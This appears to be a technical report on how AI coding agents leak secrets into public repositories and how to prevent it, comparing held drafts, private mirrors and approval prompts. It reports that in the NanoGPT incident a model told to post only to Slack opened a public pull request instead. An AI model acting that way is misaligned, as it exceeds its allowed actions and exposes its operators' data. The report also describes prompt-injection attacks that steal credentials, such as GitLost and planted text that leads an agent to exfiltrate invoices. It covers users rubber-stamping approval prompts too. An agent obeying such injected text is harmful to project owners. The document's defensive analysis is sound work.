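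The numbers for individual agents are much less reliable. Amplifying counted 514,000 pull requests by Claude Code in one week in August and 207,000 in its latest week in October. Yet its daily figures for May to October average about 94,000, or more than 650,000 a week. Amplifying calls its Claude Code total the softest of its estimates.

Other figures cover all of GitHub, but they are second-hand. Claw Times (2026) repeats a report that agents' monthly pull requests roughly quadrupled in six months and passed 17 million in March 2026. *Ninety Million Pull Requests* (basilsworkshop, 2026) cites GitHub's chief technology officer for a total of 90 million pull requests merged each month. Both numbers presumably include private repositories, since 17 million is almost as many as all the public issues and pull requests created in June. Together they imply that agents' share is at most about a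 fifth, which is close to Amplifying's estimate.

Many of these pull requests never get a human review. Amplifying examined 268 merged pull requests by agents, in repositories that belonged to an organization or had at least ten stars. Only 45.5% had a human reviewer other than the author, which contradicts the summary's claim that most merged agent work still passes a human.

Pull requests by the coding agent Devin took a median of 13.4 hours to merge when somebody reviewed them and 19 minutes when nobody did. The reviewer may have looked at the code well before the merge, but the harvesters in the decoy experiments needed only minutes.

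### Comparing attempts, accidents and confirmed leaks

| Event | Best available count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to steal secrets with hidden text | 19 from August 2025 to September 2026 | Visible instructions, project files and most comments |
| Secrets in public commits made with Claude Code | About 28,000 in December 2025 | Other agents, and anything outside commits |
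| Agents publishing private material on their own | Two cases described by AI companies | Any leak that nobody noticed or reported |
| Thefts by real attackers through an agent's public write | None reported by Nakibly and Babo or by Microsoft | Nearly everything, as neither set out to count them |

Accidents appear to be far more common than attacks. They would probably still be more common even if the census had missed 99% of the attempts and people had typed in nine tenths of the secrets themselves, which would leave about 1,900 attempts in just over a year and about 2,800 secrets in a single month.

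A single attack is likely to do more harm than a single accident, however, because the attacker is waiting for the secret and knows what it gives access to. Many accidental leaks involve test keys or abandoned projects, and no one will ever see some of them. A project that holds valuable credentials and lets strangers start its agent should take the 19 attempts seriously, especially since the attackers preferred prominent targets. For most other projects, the greater danger is that an agent or a developer will publish a secret by mistake.

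There are no good figures for private material other than credentials, because scanners can't reliably recognize it. GitGuardian's figures cover only commits, so they don't show how often agents leak secrets in comments or pull request descriptions. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collected 932,791 pull requests by five agents, which researchers could use to begin filling that gap. None of these studies measured how often reviewers notice a leak or how long they take to notice it.

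## Holding the agent's output as a draft

Holding the agent's output as a draft is one way to prevent the leaks that merge review can't, because outsiders can't read the output until somebody releases it.

A held draft differs from a draft pull request, which can't be merged but is still visible to anyone with access to the repository. GitHub describes jsweep, an agent that makes small code clean-ups, as restrained, and mentions a setting that forces all its pull requests to be drafts. This prevents accidental merges, but if jsweep copied a password into a draft pull request in a public repository, strangers could read it immediately.

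### From request to public comment

GitHub Agentic Workflows come closer to a held draft. The agent has no permission to write to GitHub, so it can only request a comment, an issue or a pull request. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes how the workflow handles a request:

1. The agent runs with read-only permissions. To post something, it sends a structured request to a local service, which adds the request to a file.
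2. When the agent has finished, the workflow stores this file with GitHub's record of the run.
3. A second language model reads the proposed text, any code changes and the agent's original instructions. It looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. If it finds any, the workflow stops without posting anything.
4. Ordinary software enforces limits on the requests, removes text that it recognizes as a credential and strips out links to unapproved sites.
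5. A separate job, which does have permission to write, creates the comment, issue or pull request.

This separation is an improvement because an attacker who takes over the agent doesn't gain a token that can change the repository, and the agent can't avoid the checks by posting directly. A hold is much safer when the agent lacks permission to publish than when it only has instructions not to. In the NanoGPT incident, OpenAI had told the model to post only to Slack, but the model opened a public pull request anyway.

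The workflow's author chooses which kinds of write the agent may request, and how many of each per run. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the default maximum is one each for issues, comments and pull requests, and ten for review comments on lines of code. If the author lists no kinds, the agent may still create an issue unless the author switches this off.

Limiting the number of issues an agent can open stops it from flooding a project but does little to prevent leaks. The text of one issue can be 65,000 characters long, and by default the agent may also attach up to ten text files of 1 MB each, so a single issue could hold a fair-sized customer database. Limiting the kinds of output is more useful if the workflow's author is strict, since an agent that can only add labels has very little space for private material. But a lax author can turn on an experimental option that lets the workflow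 merge pull requests once they meet certain automatic conditions, which could remove merge review as well.

The content checks work better for some material than for others. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) rates pattern matching as only moderately effective against leaked credentials, because it misses unfamiliar formats. Authors can tell the second model to look for other things, such as internal web addresses, but it can't be expected to recognize that an ordinary-looking name belongs to a customer if nothing in its input indicates this.

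### Previews that strangers can open

Agentic Workflows have a preview setting, `staged: true`. When it is on, the agent runs as usual, but GitHub skips the final writes and shows the proposed text in the run summary. According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the preview includes every field the agent filled in, such as the title, body and labels. A workflow author can also preview one kind of write and allow the others, for example by holding back pull requests but posting comments as normal.

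GitHub intends staged mode as a trial. It advises authors to turn the mode on, read the previews, adjust the agent's instructions until the output looks right, and then turn it off. The guide gives no way to publish a preview unchanged. Once staged mode is off, the agent starts afresh on the next event, and its language model may write something different. A maintainer who was happy with the previews has therefore approved the agent's general behaviour, not the text that will appear.

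A team could still leave staged mode on permanently and copy the good previews into GitHub by hand. This would hold the output as a draft in a private repository, but almost certainly not in a public one, because strangers can open the previews there. Anyone with read access can see a run's summary, according to GitHub's *Viewing workflow run history*, and everyone has read access to a public repository. GitHub's *Using workflow run logs* adds that visitors to a public repository must be signed in, but anyone can create an account.

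The stored files reveal even more than the preview. GitHub's *Artifacts* lists the agent's prompt, logs and proposed writes among the files each run uploads. Anyone signed in with read access can download such files, according to GitHub's *Downloading workflow artifacts*, and GitHub keeps them for 90 days by default.

The workflow uploads these files whether or not staged mode is on, so they may also expose text that the checks blocked. If the second model blocks a comment because it contains a customer's name, GitHub never posts the comment, but a stranger can probably download the stored file in which the model read it. A recognizable password may be better protected, since GitHub's diagrams show a step that redacts secrets before the second model's check.

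These conclusions follow from GitHub's general rules, because GitHub doesn't say who can read the previews of a public repository. A team can check by running a staged workflow with a harmless phrase in its output, then looking for that phrase from an unconnected account.

A preview probably has far fewer readers than an issue, because most visitors to a project never open its workflow runs. But an attacker who had planted instructions would have good reason to look there, and could tell from the public workflow file that staged mode is on.

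### Why buffering did not stop GitLost

The GitLost workflow buffered and filtered the agent's writes, but this did not stop the leak. The workflow's configuration allowed the agent to reply to issues, as InfoQ reports, and a single comment stayed within the limit. The private README contained no credential for a filter to detect.

None of these limits depends on where the text came from. A maintainer who read the proposed comment could have noticed that it quoted a private repository, but the workflow had no step for reviewing it.

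GitHub left out this human check on purpose, arguing in its specification that "manual approval gates create bottlenecks, defeating automation's purpose". That objection is fair for a project that receives hundreds of issues a day. But without a person reviewing the output, buffering only delays publication until the automatic checks finish, and any leak they miss becomes public.

The specification acknowledges that an agent under attack may still produce text that looks legitimate but is wrong for its context. It recommends monitoring and periodic review for this remaining risk. Like merge review, both usually happen after publication, which is too late to prevent a leak.

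A better automatic check could have stopped this comment. GitHub said in its account of the security design that it planned further controls based on whether a repository is public or private. A rule that kept text from private repositories out of public ones could be applied without judging whether the text looked sensitive. It would be harder to apply if the agent had paraphrased the README, because the system would then have to track everything the agent had read.

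### Where cloud agents keep a finished change

Some cloud agents keep their work on the vendor's servers until the user decides to publish it. Others push a branch to GitHub before the user clicks the button to create a pull request. In a public repository, anyone can read that branch, so only agents that wait to push hold their output as a draft.

| Agent | Is a branch on GitHub before the user decides? | What the user's decision controls | Important exception |
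|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | Yes | Creating a pull request | Some tasks open one without asking |
| Anthropic's Claude Code in the cloud | Yes | Creating a pull request | Without GitHub access, the session can't push |
| OpenAI's Codex in the cloud | Apparently not | Sending the change to GitHub | A task started from a pull request can push to its branch |
| Google's Jules | No | Publishing a branch or a pull request | None found in Google's guide |

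Claude Code works on a copy of the repository in a virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Code in the cloud*, Claude pushes its branch to GitHub when it reaches a stopping point. The user then inspects the changes and can click "Create PR". If the repository is public, anyone can already read the branch by then. The user can create a draft pull request instead, but only after Claude has pushed the branch.

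None of the three permission modes available for Claude Code in the cloud has the user check the text before it is pushed. In one mode, Claude Code edits files and pushes the branch without asking for approval. In another, an automatic classifier reviews its actions in place of the user. In the third, it proposes a plan and waits for approval before editing, so the user approves the work before there is any text to check. An organization that runs these sessions on its own machines can configure how they push, so it could presumably add a hold before the push.

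A user can also hold the agent's output as a draft on Anthropic's own servers by uploading a local copy of a repository instead of connecting to GitHub. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* says that such a session can't push its results back unless the user has also set up GitHub access. The same applies to GitLab and Bitbucket projects, which Claude Code can accept only as uploads.

A user who takes this route has to retrieve the changes without Anthropic's tool for moving a cloud session to the user's own terminal, because that tool works only if the session has pushed its branch. The upload includes the repository's full history and any uncommitted changes to tracked files, although on most systems Claude Code leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names typical of credentials. A user who wants to keep a draft from the public may therefore have to give Anthropic more material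 than the task needs.

Codex seems to hold its work as a draft by default. *OpenAI Codex* (Willison, 2025), written when OpenAI launched the agent, described it working in its own environment for about 8 to 10 minutes and then showing the user a comparison of the old and new code. The user can then ask for more changes or create a pull request. OpenAI's *Codex web* also mentions applying the changes on the user's own computer, without publishing them. OpenAI's overview doesn't promise that nothing reaches GitHub before the user creates a pull request, but a user's forum request titled *Codex* asked for automatic pushes to a branch "even without confirmation", which would make little sense if Codex already pushed automatically.

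There is no longer a hold when someone calls on Codex from an existing pull request. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, a user can ask for a fix in a comment, and Codex can then push it to the pull request's branch if it has permission. As with Copilot, a team needs to know where its tasks start to tell whether there is a hold.

Jules has the clearest publication step of the four. The user clicks "Publish branch" or "Publish PR" to send the changes to GitHub, according to Google's *Reviewing code changes*. In August, Google (2025) added a button that publishes unfinished work at any point in a task, but the user still decides whether to publish.

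In the timeline with the leap-year fault, Jules would have put the customer's name on Google's servers at 09:04 instead of on a public branch. If the maintainer had opened the changes at 14:00 and noticed the name, they could have had it removed before publishing anything. There would have been no branch to delete and no request to GitHub's support staff. If the maintainer had clicked "Publish branch" at 09:05 without reading the changes, the outcome would have been almost the same as before.

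The user also needs to see everything the click will publish. When Jules finishes, it shows the branch name and commit message along with the changes. Claude Code generates a pull request's title and description when the user clicks "Create PR", and Anthropic mentions no step for checking them first. Someone who removed a customer's name from the code could still publish it in the description.

A held draft can leak if the workspace that contains it is shared. On Anthropic's Pro and Max plans, a user can share a session with anyone logged in to Claude's website. Anthropic warns that sessions may contain code and credentials from private repositories, and by default it doesn't check whether people who open a shared session have access to the repository. Sharing is off until the user turns it on, so the leak is avoidable, but changing that one setting is enough to cause it.

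### What a project gives up

The biggest drawback is that the agent can no longer reply automatically. A triage agent is useful because it can respond to a new issue within minutes, for example by asking for a missing version number or pointing to an existing fix. If maintainers release its comments at 09:00 and 17:00 each day, and issues arrive evenly around the clock, a reply waits 6 hours 40 minutes on average. An issue that arrives just after 17:00 waits until the next morning. By then, the person who opened it may have lost interest, or a maintainer may have already answered it.

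Holding a change back also limits automated follow-up work. Claude Code has an optional feature that watches a pull request, pushes fixes when tests fail and replies to reviewers. It posts the replies from the user's own GitHub account, with a label showing that the agent wrote them. This can save a developer a lot of tedious work, but the feature can't operate on a change that hasn't reached GitHub. If a team holds the first version and then turns the feature on, only that version is protected, because the agent makes later pushes and replies publicly without a human check.

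Holding a change also delays the project's automated tests. Cloud agents can run many tests in their own environments, so they will often find ordinary faults before publication. They may miss a fault that appears only on another operating system or in a test that needs the project's own credentials. The extra delay may be small for Agentic Workflows because, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the pull requests they create don't start the project's automated tests by default.

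Holding the agent's output as a draft prevents outsiders from seeing the change and commenting on it. In an open project, an outsider may know that the leap-year fault also affects another calendar, or may already be working on a fix, so two people may do the same work without knowing it. This matters less for a company's public project that gets few outside contributions.

Some drafts also go unread. Many agent pull requests already merge without human review, and a project that doesn't find time to review public pull requests is unlikely to be better at checking a separate queue of private ones. Previews in Agentic Workflows are especially easy to forget, because a maintainer has to open the right workflow and then the right run to find them. An unread draft doesn't leak anything, but the work that went into it is wasted.

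Teams that grow tired of the queue will look for ways around it. The user who asked for Codex to push automatically wanted a program to collect the results from GitHub without any clicking. The complaint was reasonable, since a pull request created only to move code stays in the project's history indefinitely. Automatic pushing would be a harmless convenience in a private repository, but in a public one the output would no longer be held as a draft before publication.

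### Tasks that lose little

A held draft works well for tasks where nobody outside the project is waiting for an answer. Code clean-ups like jsweep's, documentation checks and new tests for old code can all wait a day without inconvenience. A developer who intends to read the result anyway loses almost nothing if the agent shows the changes before pushing them. For this kind of work, choosing an agent that waits is probably the easiest protection against accidental leaks.

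Security fixes can even benefit, because attackers can't study a fix that is still held. The maintainer can check it first, then publish it and merge it soon afterwards. The project's tests may still need time to run between publishing and merging, but minutes of exposure are much better than the five hours in the timeline.

Holding output as a draft most reduces the usefulness of agents that communicate with people outside the project. A review agent that helps outside contributors has to post its comments where they can read them, and delay removes much of its value. A triage agent can stay partly useful if the project lets it add labels immediately and holds back only its comments. Agentic Workflows support this with a preview setting that can be applied to individual kinds of write, but in a public repository anyone who signs in could still read the previewed comments.

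## Working in a private copy of the repository

A team can also keep an agent's output from outsiders by having the agent work in a private copy of the public repository. The agent pushes branches and opens pull requests there, a person reviews them, and only approved changes go to the public repository. Merge review can prevent leaks here because the reviewer reads the agent's work before outsiders can. Unlike drafts held on some vendors' servers, a private copy works with any agent that can push to a repository.

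### From a private branch to a public pull request

An ordinary fork won't do on GitHub. According to GitHub's *Forks*, a repository and all its forks share one visibility setting, so a fork of a public repository is always public. The team needs a mirror instead, which is a separate repository with the same files and history. For the date converter, the method would go like this:

1. A maintainer creates an empty private repository, clones the public one and pushes the clone into it. *When Forking is not an option for your public git repos*, a developer's blog post, gives the commands.
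2. A scheduled job copies new changes from the public main branch to the mirror.
3. The maintainer gives the agent a token that can write to the mirror and nowhere else.
4. The agent pushes its branch to the mirror and opens a pull request there.
5. A person reviews the pull request and asks for corrections.
6. That person copies the approved change to a public branch and opens a public pull request.

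The mirror only ensures that whatever the agent writes on GitHub reaches the team first. It offers little protection if the agent's token can also write to the public repository, and it does not prevent prompt injection.

Commits in the mirror should also stay out of the storage that a repository shares with its forks. *GitHub private repo access control can be circumvented in certain cases* (2020) explains that GitHub keeps private copies of public repositories out of that storage. But a change in visibility can still expose commits. Truffle Security warned in 2024 that making a private repository public exposed commits already made in its private forks. GitHub now states that such forks split off into private networks of their own, but a mirror that was separate from the start does not depend on that split.

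### The precedent of unpublished security fixes

Developers have for years prepared security fixes in private copies of the repository, because an ordinary pull request shows attackers where the flaw is before users can install the fix. GitLab's *Merge requests for confidential issues* warns that a merge request in a public repository is public even when the issue it fixes is confidential. In *Creating merge request from a confidential issue on a private fork*, a user asked for a private alternative to stop a flaw from leaking "in the process of fixing it".

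GitLab, unlike GitHub, allows a private fork of a public project. A developer opens the confidential issue, chooses "Create confidential merge request" and selects the private fork. The branch, the commits and the merge request stay in the fork until the developer opens a second merge request to the public project. GitLab advises keeping the fork in the same group as the original, so that the same people have access to both. A fork in a different group could expose the fix to people who shouldn't see it.

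GitHub makes an exception to its rule on forks for fixing security vulnerabilities. GitHub's *Collaborating in a temporary private fork to resolve a repository security vulnerability* describes how an administrator writes a draft security advisory (an unpublished notice about a flaw) and starts a private fork from it. Invited collaborators push their changes to the fork and open pull requests there. An administrator then merges all the open pull requests into the public repository at once.

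This feature protects confidentiality but weakens some safeguards for integrity. When the administrator merges, GitHub doesn't enforce the main branch's protection rules, so a team that normally requires an approval can skip it without noticing. Automated tests don't run in the fork either, because GitHub blocks outside services and its own automation from accessing it. That probably also excludes agents that run inside GitHub Actions. An agent on a developer's own computer could still work on a clone of the fork, but the team would have to enforce the review requirement themselves.

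Some large projects maintain permanent private copies. GitLab's engineers fix ordinary bugs in public repositories and most vulnerabilities in private mirrors, according to GitLab's *Patch Releases*. They copy the security fixes to the public repositories only after users can download the patched versions. OpenShift, Red Hat's platform for running applications, has a GitHub organization of private forks, which automated tools create and update.

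The practice now extends to the output of AI tools. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent them privately to six open-source projects. Posting every finding as a public issue would have overwhelmed the maintainers with false alarms and shown attackers the real flaws.

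### GitHub's Private Mirrors App

GitHub (2024) also released a beta version of the Private Mirrors App, an open-source tool for making private copies for purposes other than security fixes. It is meant for companies that must review their employees' code before contributing it to public projects. The app's documentation lists concerns that keep companies from contributing, including leaks of credentials, intellectual property, and personal or health data. A company that lets agents contribute to public projects has the same concerns.

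The app manages a public fork of the outside project and one or more private mirrors of that fork. Employees work in a mirror, where the company can require approval from a particular team. After approval, the app copies the change to the public fork, and an employee opens a pull request from there to the outside project.

The change becomes public when it reaches the fork, before anyone opens that last pull request, and deleting the fork may not remove the change. The private approval is therefore a reviewer's last chance to prevent a leak.

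Capital One, an American bank, is the best-documented user. In 2024 it was building the app into a portal for its open-source contributions, according to the description of GitHub's conference session *Contributing with confidence*. The description gives no results, such as how many leaks the bank's reviewers caught, and doesn't mention agents. The app is also less finished than a built-in GitHub feature. Companies have to host it themselves, it is still in beta according to its documentation, and GitHub's support contracts don't cover it.

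### What can leak at the moment of transfer

Suppose the agent copies the customer's name into the leap-year test in its first commit. The maintainer notices, and the agent's second commit replaces it with an invented name. The comparison of old and new code no longer shows the customer's name, so the maintainer approves the pull request. If somebody then pushes the agent's branch to the public repository, the customer's name becomes public, because Git sends every commit in the branch's history that the public repository lacks, including the agent's first commit, which anyone can then open.

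A squash merge avoids this by combining the branch's changes into a single new commit. Each Git commit points to the one before it, and the new commit points to the latest commit on the main branch instead of the agent's two commits. Those two therefore stay in the mirror when somebody pushes the new commit.

| In the mirror | After pushing the agent's branch | After publishing one fresh commit |
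|---|---|---|
| Final version of the files | Public | Public |
| Earlier versions, including deleted text | Public | Private |
| Messages of the earlier commits | Public | Private, unless the new message repeats them |
| Branch name | Public, unless somebody renames the branch | Private, unless somebody reuses it |
| Authors' names and email addresses | Public | Public only if the new commit includes them |
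| Description and comments of the private pull request | Private, unless somebody copies them | Private, unless somebody copies them |

The fresh commit must also be based directly on the public history. If the team has added a workflow file containing an internal server's name to the mirror's main branch, pushing a later change from that branch will also publish the commit that added the file, even if the change itself is harmless. Applying the approved change to a clean copy of the public main branch prevents this.

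GitHub's announcement of the Private Mirrors App recommends squash merging when commits contain keys or documents that should stay private. According to its documentation, the app never rewrites commits and keeps the history, authors and signatures intact. This is compatible with the recommendation if a person squashes the work before the app copies it, but the app won't clean up a history that the team forgot to squash. Keeping the author information can also publish an employee's work email address.

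Commit messages need a separate check. When GitHub squashes several commits, the message it suggests normally includes all the old ones. A line such as "remove Acme's customer from test" would then reveal the client whose data the team had removed. The session-log link in Copilot's commits might also reveal the mirror's name, even though outsiders couldn't open the log.

Software can do some of this cleaning. Google uses Copybara to move code between confidential and public repositories. One Google project's Copybara settings load rules for scrubbing code, documentation and commit messages, and squash the history on the first run. Such rules work for predictable material like internal comments, but are likely to miss a name that nobody thought to list.

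Branch names can leak even when the branch stays in the private copy. Ceph's *Building and Testing a CVE Fix*, a guide for developers of the Ceph storage system, tells them not to mention the flaw in a branch name, because the names of privately pushed branches still appear in the project's public build and test records. The guide also warns against putting credentials in test settings, because Ceph archives those publicly. According to OpenShift's *Private Repositories and Fixing Embargoed CVEs*, the logs of a private repository's tests are also public unless the team has set up a restricted display for them.

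Finally, the public pull request needs its own title and description. The reviewer should either write them or approve their exact text along with the change.

### What a private copy cannot stage

A mirror contains a project's code and its history, but not the conversations around it. When a user reports the leap-year fault and the triage agent needs to ask which version they have, it has to ask in the public issue. The team could have the agent write its reply in the mirror, then paste it into the issue by hand, but approving a comment would then involve a second repository and the comment would be no safer.

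The same applies to agents that review strangers' pull requests, which are already public. The team could invite an outside contributor into the mirror, but that person could read everything in it, including any private material the agent put there by mistake. GitHub's temporary forks handle this better because each belongs to one advisory and has its own list of collaborators. An outsider who reports a flaw can start the fork, as GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability* explains, but only a maintainer can merge from it.

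### Synchronisation and conflicts

Two copies of a project drift apart unless someone synchronises them. When GitHub (2020) published its product documentation, it kept a private repository for work on unreleased features. It found no existing tool that could synchronise the public and private repositories in both directions, so it worked with an outside developer to build one that ran on a schedule without human involvement. Anything a person merges into the private main branch therefore becomes public at the next run. That suits text that is ready to publish, but it leaves no time to catch a mistake after the merge.

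Simpler tools can destroy work. Forgejo is an open-source alternative to GitHub, and *Repository Mirrors*, a part of its manual, warns that automatic mirroring overwrites any changes in the destination. If a team used such a tool to update the public repository from the private copy, it could erase a volunteer's merged fix. Copybara reduces this risk by requiring users to choose one repository as the authoritative version.

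Conflicts arise when the public code changes while the agent's work is still private. GitLab's public and security branches diverge every time its release managers merge security fixes, and *Security Releases as a Release Manager* describes a scheduled process for handling this. GitHub's temporary forks are stricter, since one conflicting pull request prevents the administrator from merging any of the fork's pull requests. Conflicts should be rare for a small change that waits a few hours, but an agent that spends a week reorganizing a busy project in private will probably meet many.

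People can find it confusing to move a fix from the private copy back to the public project, too. In *Workflow very unclear for confidential merge requests*, someone fixing a flaw in the GNOME desktop project reports that they created the private fork and merge request but found no explanation of how to return the finished fix to the original project.

### Duplicated tests and credentials

The lack of automated tests is the main complaint about GitHub's temporary forks. In a 2026 discussion, GitHub acknowledged that maintainers must either merge untested fixes or maintain a separate private repository. One maintainer replied that this kept their project from using the feature at all. In its plan for adding tests, GitHub notes that some maintainers end up releasing "a fix for the fix". GitHub is working on the change but has given no date, because test runs could leak a flaw through connected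 services.

An ordinary private mirror can run tests, but the team has to copy over the settings and any credentials the tests need. OpenShift's tools automate most of this but leave out handwritten test jobs. Copied credentials might also give an agent access to more systems, and the team must remember to replace them in both the original repository and the mirror. GitHub's plan for temporary forks would withhold an organization's credentials from test runs, which is a sensible rule for a mirror where an agent can change the code being tested.

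Nobody seems to have measured and published how many working hours a private mirror adds, or how many failed synchronisations and conflicts it causes. GitLab reports that a security fix usually needs four merge requests, but most of them carry the fix to older versions that GitLab still supports. Ordinary bug fixes need such copies too, so the number is weak evidence of how much work secrecy adds. A team considering a mirror could time a dozen of its agent's tasks with and without one.

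### Lost public discussion

A private mirror delays help from people outside the team, as a held draft does. After GitHub opened its documentation, its suppliers could copy the repository, try out solutions and propose fixes. Before that, they had exchanged long messages with GitHub's staff.

Some maintainers now think that even security flaws are not always worth handling in secret. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, would handle reports of low and medium severity in public from 26 October. They were overwhelmed, and over 90% of the submissions in recent years were less than high severity. Working in the open lets anyone help to assess a report. The maintainers still keep serious flaws private.

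Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team of the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that confidentiality matters much less now that attackers can find the same flaws with their own language models. If that is right, the precedent of unpublished fixes is becoming somewhat weaker, and a private copy protects a security fix less than it once did.

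However, this argument applies only to secrets that an attacker can rediscover from the public code. No model can work out a customer's date of birth or a randomly generated password by studying the date converter. A project could therefore let its agent fix minor flaws in public and use the mirror for tasks where the agent also reads customer complaints, internal chat or other private repositories.

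## Requiring approval before anything is posted

With approval before posting, a person reads and approves each public write individually before the agent creates it. Unlike merge review, this happens early enough to prevent a leak, and it can cover comments and issues as well as code. It also works for replies to public issues, which a private copy can't stage. Its main weakness is that people get used to saying yes. In one test with 1,053 people, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command.

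### Before the run, before the post or before the merge

A project can ask for human approval at three points, and the person sees something different at each.

| Point of approval | What the person can inspect | What a refusal prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent runs | The issue or pull request that would start the agent | Everything the agent would have done |
| Before the agent posts | The text the agent wants to publish | That one public write |
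| Before the merge | Text and code that outsiders can already read | The change reaching the main branch |

GitHub lets a project require a maintainer's approval before an outsider's contribution can start a workflow. *GitInject*, which measured attacks on fully automatic workflows, discusses this safeguard in an appendix. Until the maintainer approves, the agent cannot run and no attack can succeed. But approval neither restricts the agent nor sanitizes the contributor's text, so an approved workflow is as exposed as one without the safeguard. The safeguard therefore works only if the maintainer recognizes the attack before approving, and each refusal also denies the contributor an automated review.

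Approval before the run does little to prevent accidental leaks. In the timeline, the request to fix the leap-year fault was genuine, and any sensible maintainer would have approved it. The problem arose later, when the agent put the customer's name in a test. A person could have prevented the leak only by checking the agent's text before the agent pushed it.

### Prompts in desktop and command-line agents

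The most familiar form of approval before posting is an on-screen prompt. Before the agent uses a tool, the program shows the user the proposed action and waits for them to allow or refuse it. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the MCP specification calls for people to approve tool calls, but adds that this protection is meaningful only if the user checks every detail.

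Products differ in which actions need approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the default in OpenAI's Codex. The agent can read files, edit one folder and run local commands freely, but it must ask before doing anything else, such as connecting to the network. Posting to GitHub requires the network, so the agent should normally have to ask first.

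Users can usually choose how broadly to approve an action. Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a similar choice in the command-line version of Copilot. Only one-time approval counts as approval before posting, because a user who approves all comments for a session consents to text that the agent hasn't written yet.

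Claude Code also used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in a mode where an automated classifier allows or blocks each action, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users who want to approve every post themselves have to choose a different mode.

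Even when a prompt appears, it may not show the user what the agent will publish. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. If the agent has saved its comment in a file, such a prompt may show the file's name but none of the comment. A prompt for a push may likewise name the branch without showing the commits.

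### An approval step in a workflow

An agent that runs in a workflow has no user at a screen, so a team has to build a pause for approval into the workflow. GitHub's Agentic Workflows normally post as soon as the automatic checks pass, but GitHub explains how to add a job after those checks that waits for a named reviewer's approval. The reviewer approves or rejects the job on the workflow run's page, and the workflow posts the text only if the reviewer approves.

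GitHub itself enforces the pause for approval, so an agent under attack cannot skip it. This improves on the GitLost workflow, which had no approval step.

GitHub's example needs changes before a reviewer can use it to catch a leak. The sample approval job only prints a confirmation, so the reviewer has to look for the proposed text elsewhere in the run. A single approval also releases everything the agent requested in that run. If the agent proposed ten comments and one contains a password, the reviewer has to reject all ten or find another way to post the other nine.

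In a public repository, signed-in strangers may be able to read a comment while it waits for approval, and even after the reviewer rejects it, as they may with the previews in staged mode.

Running the workflow from a private repository would avoid this, and GitHub documents that arrangement. However, GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* states that teams on the Free, Pro and Team plans can require reviewers only in public repositories. A team without the more expensive Enterprise plan can therefore require this approval only where strangers can probably read the text before it is approved.

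### What the approver needs to see

Suppose the agent working on the date converter asks to post a comment that mentions "Ana Ruiz, born 29 February 1992". A maintainer would probably approve it, because the name and date look like invented test data. The maintainer would hesitate if the approval prompt also showed that the agent had just read a customer's complaint in the private support system.

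For a decision about a leak, the approver needs four pieces of information:

- the exact destination, including the repository and the issue, pull request or branch;
- the audience there, such as "everyone, plus ten people by email";
- the complete raw text, including anything that GitHub doesn't display, along with branch names, commit messages and attached files;
- the private sources that the agent read before writing.

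The approver should see the raw text because a formatted preview leaves out hidden passages, where an agent under attack could put stolen data. Long files are also hard to review. The credentials file that Copilot committed in Guan's demonstration was 158 kilobytes, which would take nearly two hours to read as ordinary prose. An approver should reject an unexplained file of that size without reading it.

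Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much such information helps in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text misleads the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file and then asking to send it. The recipient is correct and the file's name looks harmless, so the request seems fine unless the approver knows where the file's contents came from.

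The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and divided them among four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
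| Those details, the user's restrictions and a log of the agent's steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, although it roughly doubled the time per decision. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is less certain, with an adjusted 95% interval from 19.7 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, both detailed prompts did equally badly, with 7 bad approvals out of 30 each.

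Hossain and colleagues also recommend taking the details from a trusted record of what the agent did, because a hijacked agent may misrepresent its actions. If the text changes after the person approves it, the system should check again. Both rules suit public writes, where a small edit can add a password to a harmless comment.

### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't show how people respond to dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

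Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

The test may have made people look more careless than they are. The testers were working on somebody else's project in a test environment, so they had less to lose than its owner would. They also judged commands, which are probably harder to assess than a comment in plain English. Anthropic had an interest in the result too, since it wants its agent to work for longer without interruption and used the result to justify replacing approval prompts with its classifier. But even if people in real projects caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

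Many users switch off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal Codex users had allowed every command beginning with "python". A Python command can do almost anything, including posting to a website, so allowing them all removes most of the protection. These figures support what Invariant's researchers suspected in 2025, that many users behaved this way.

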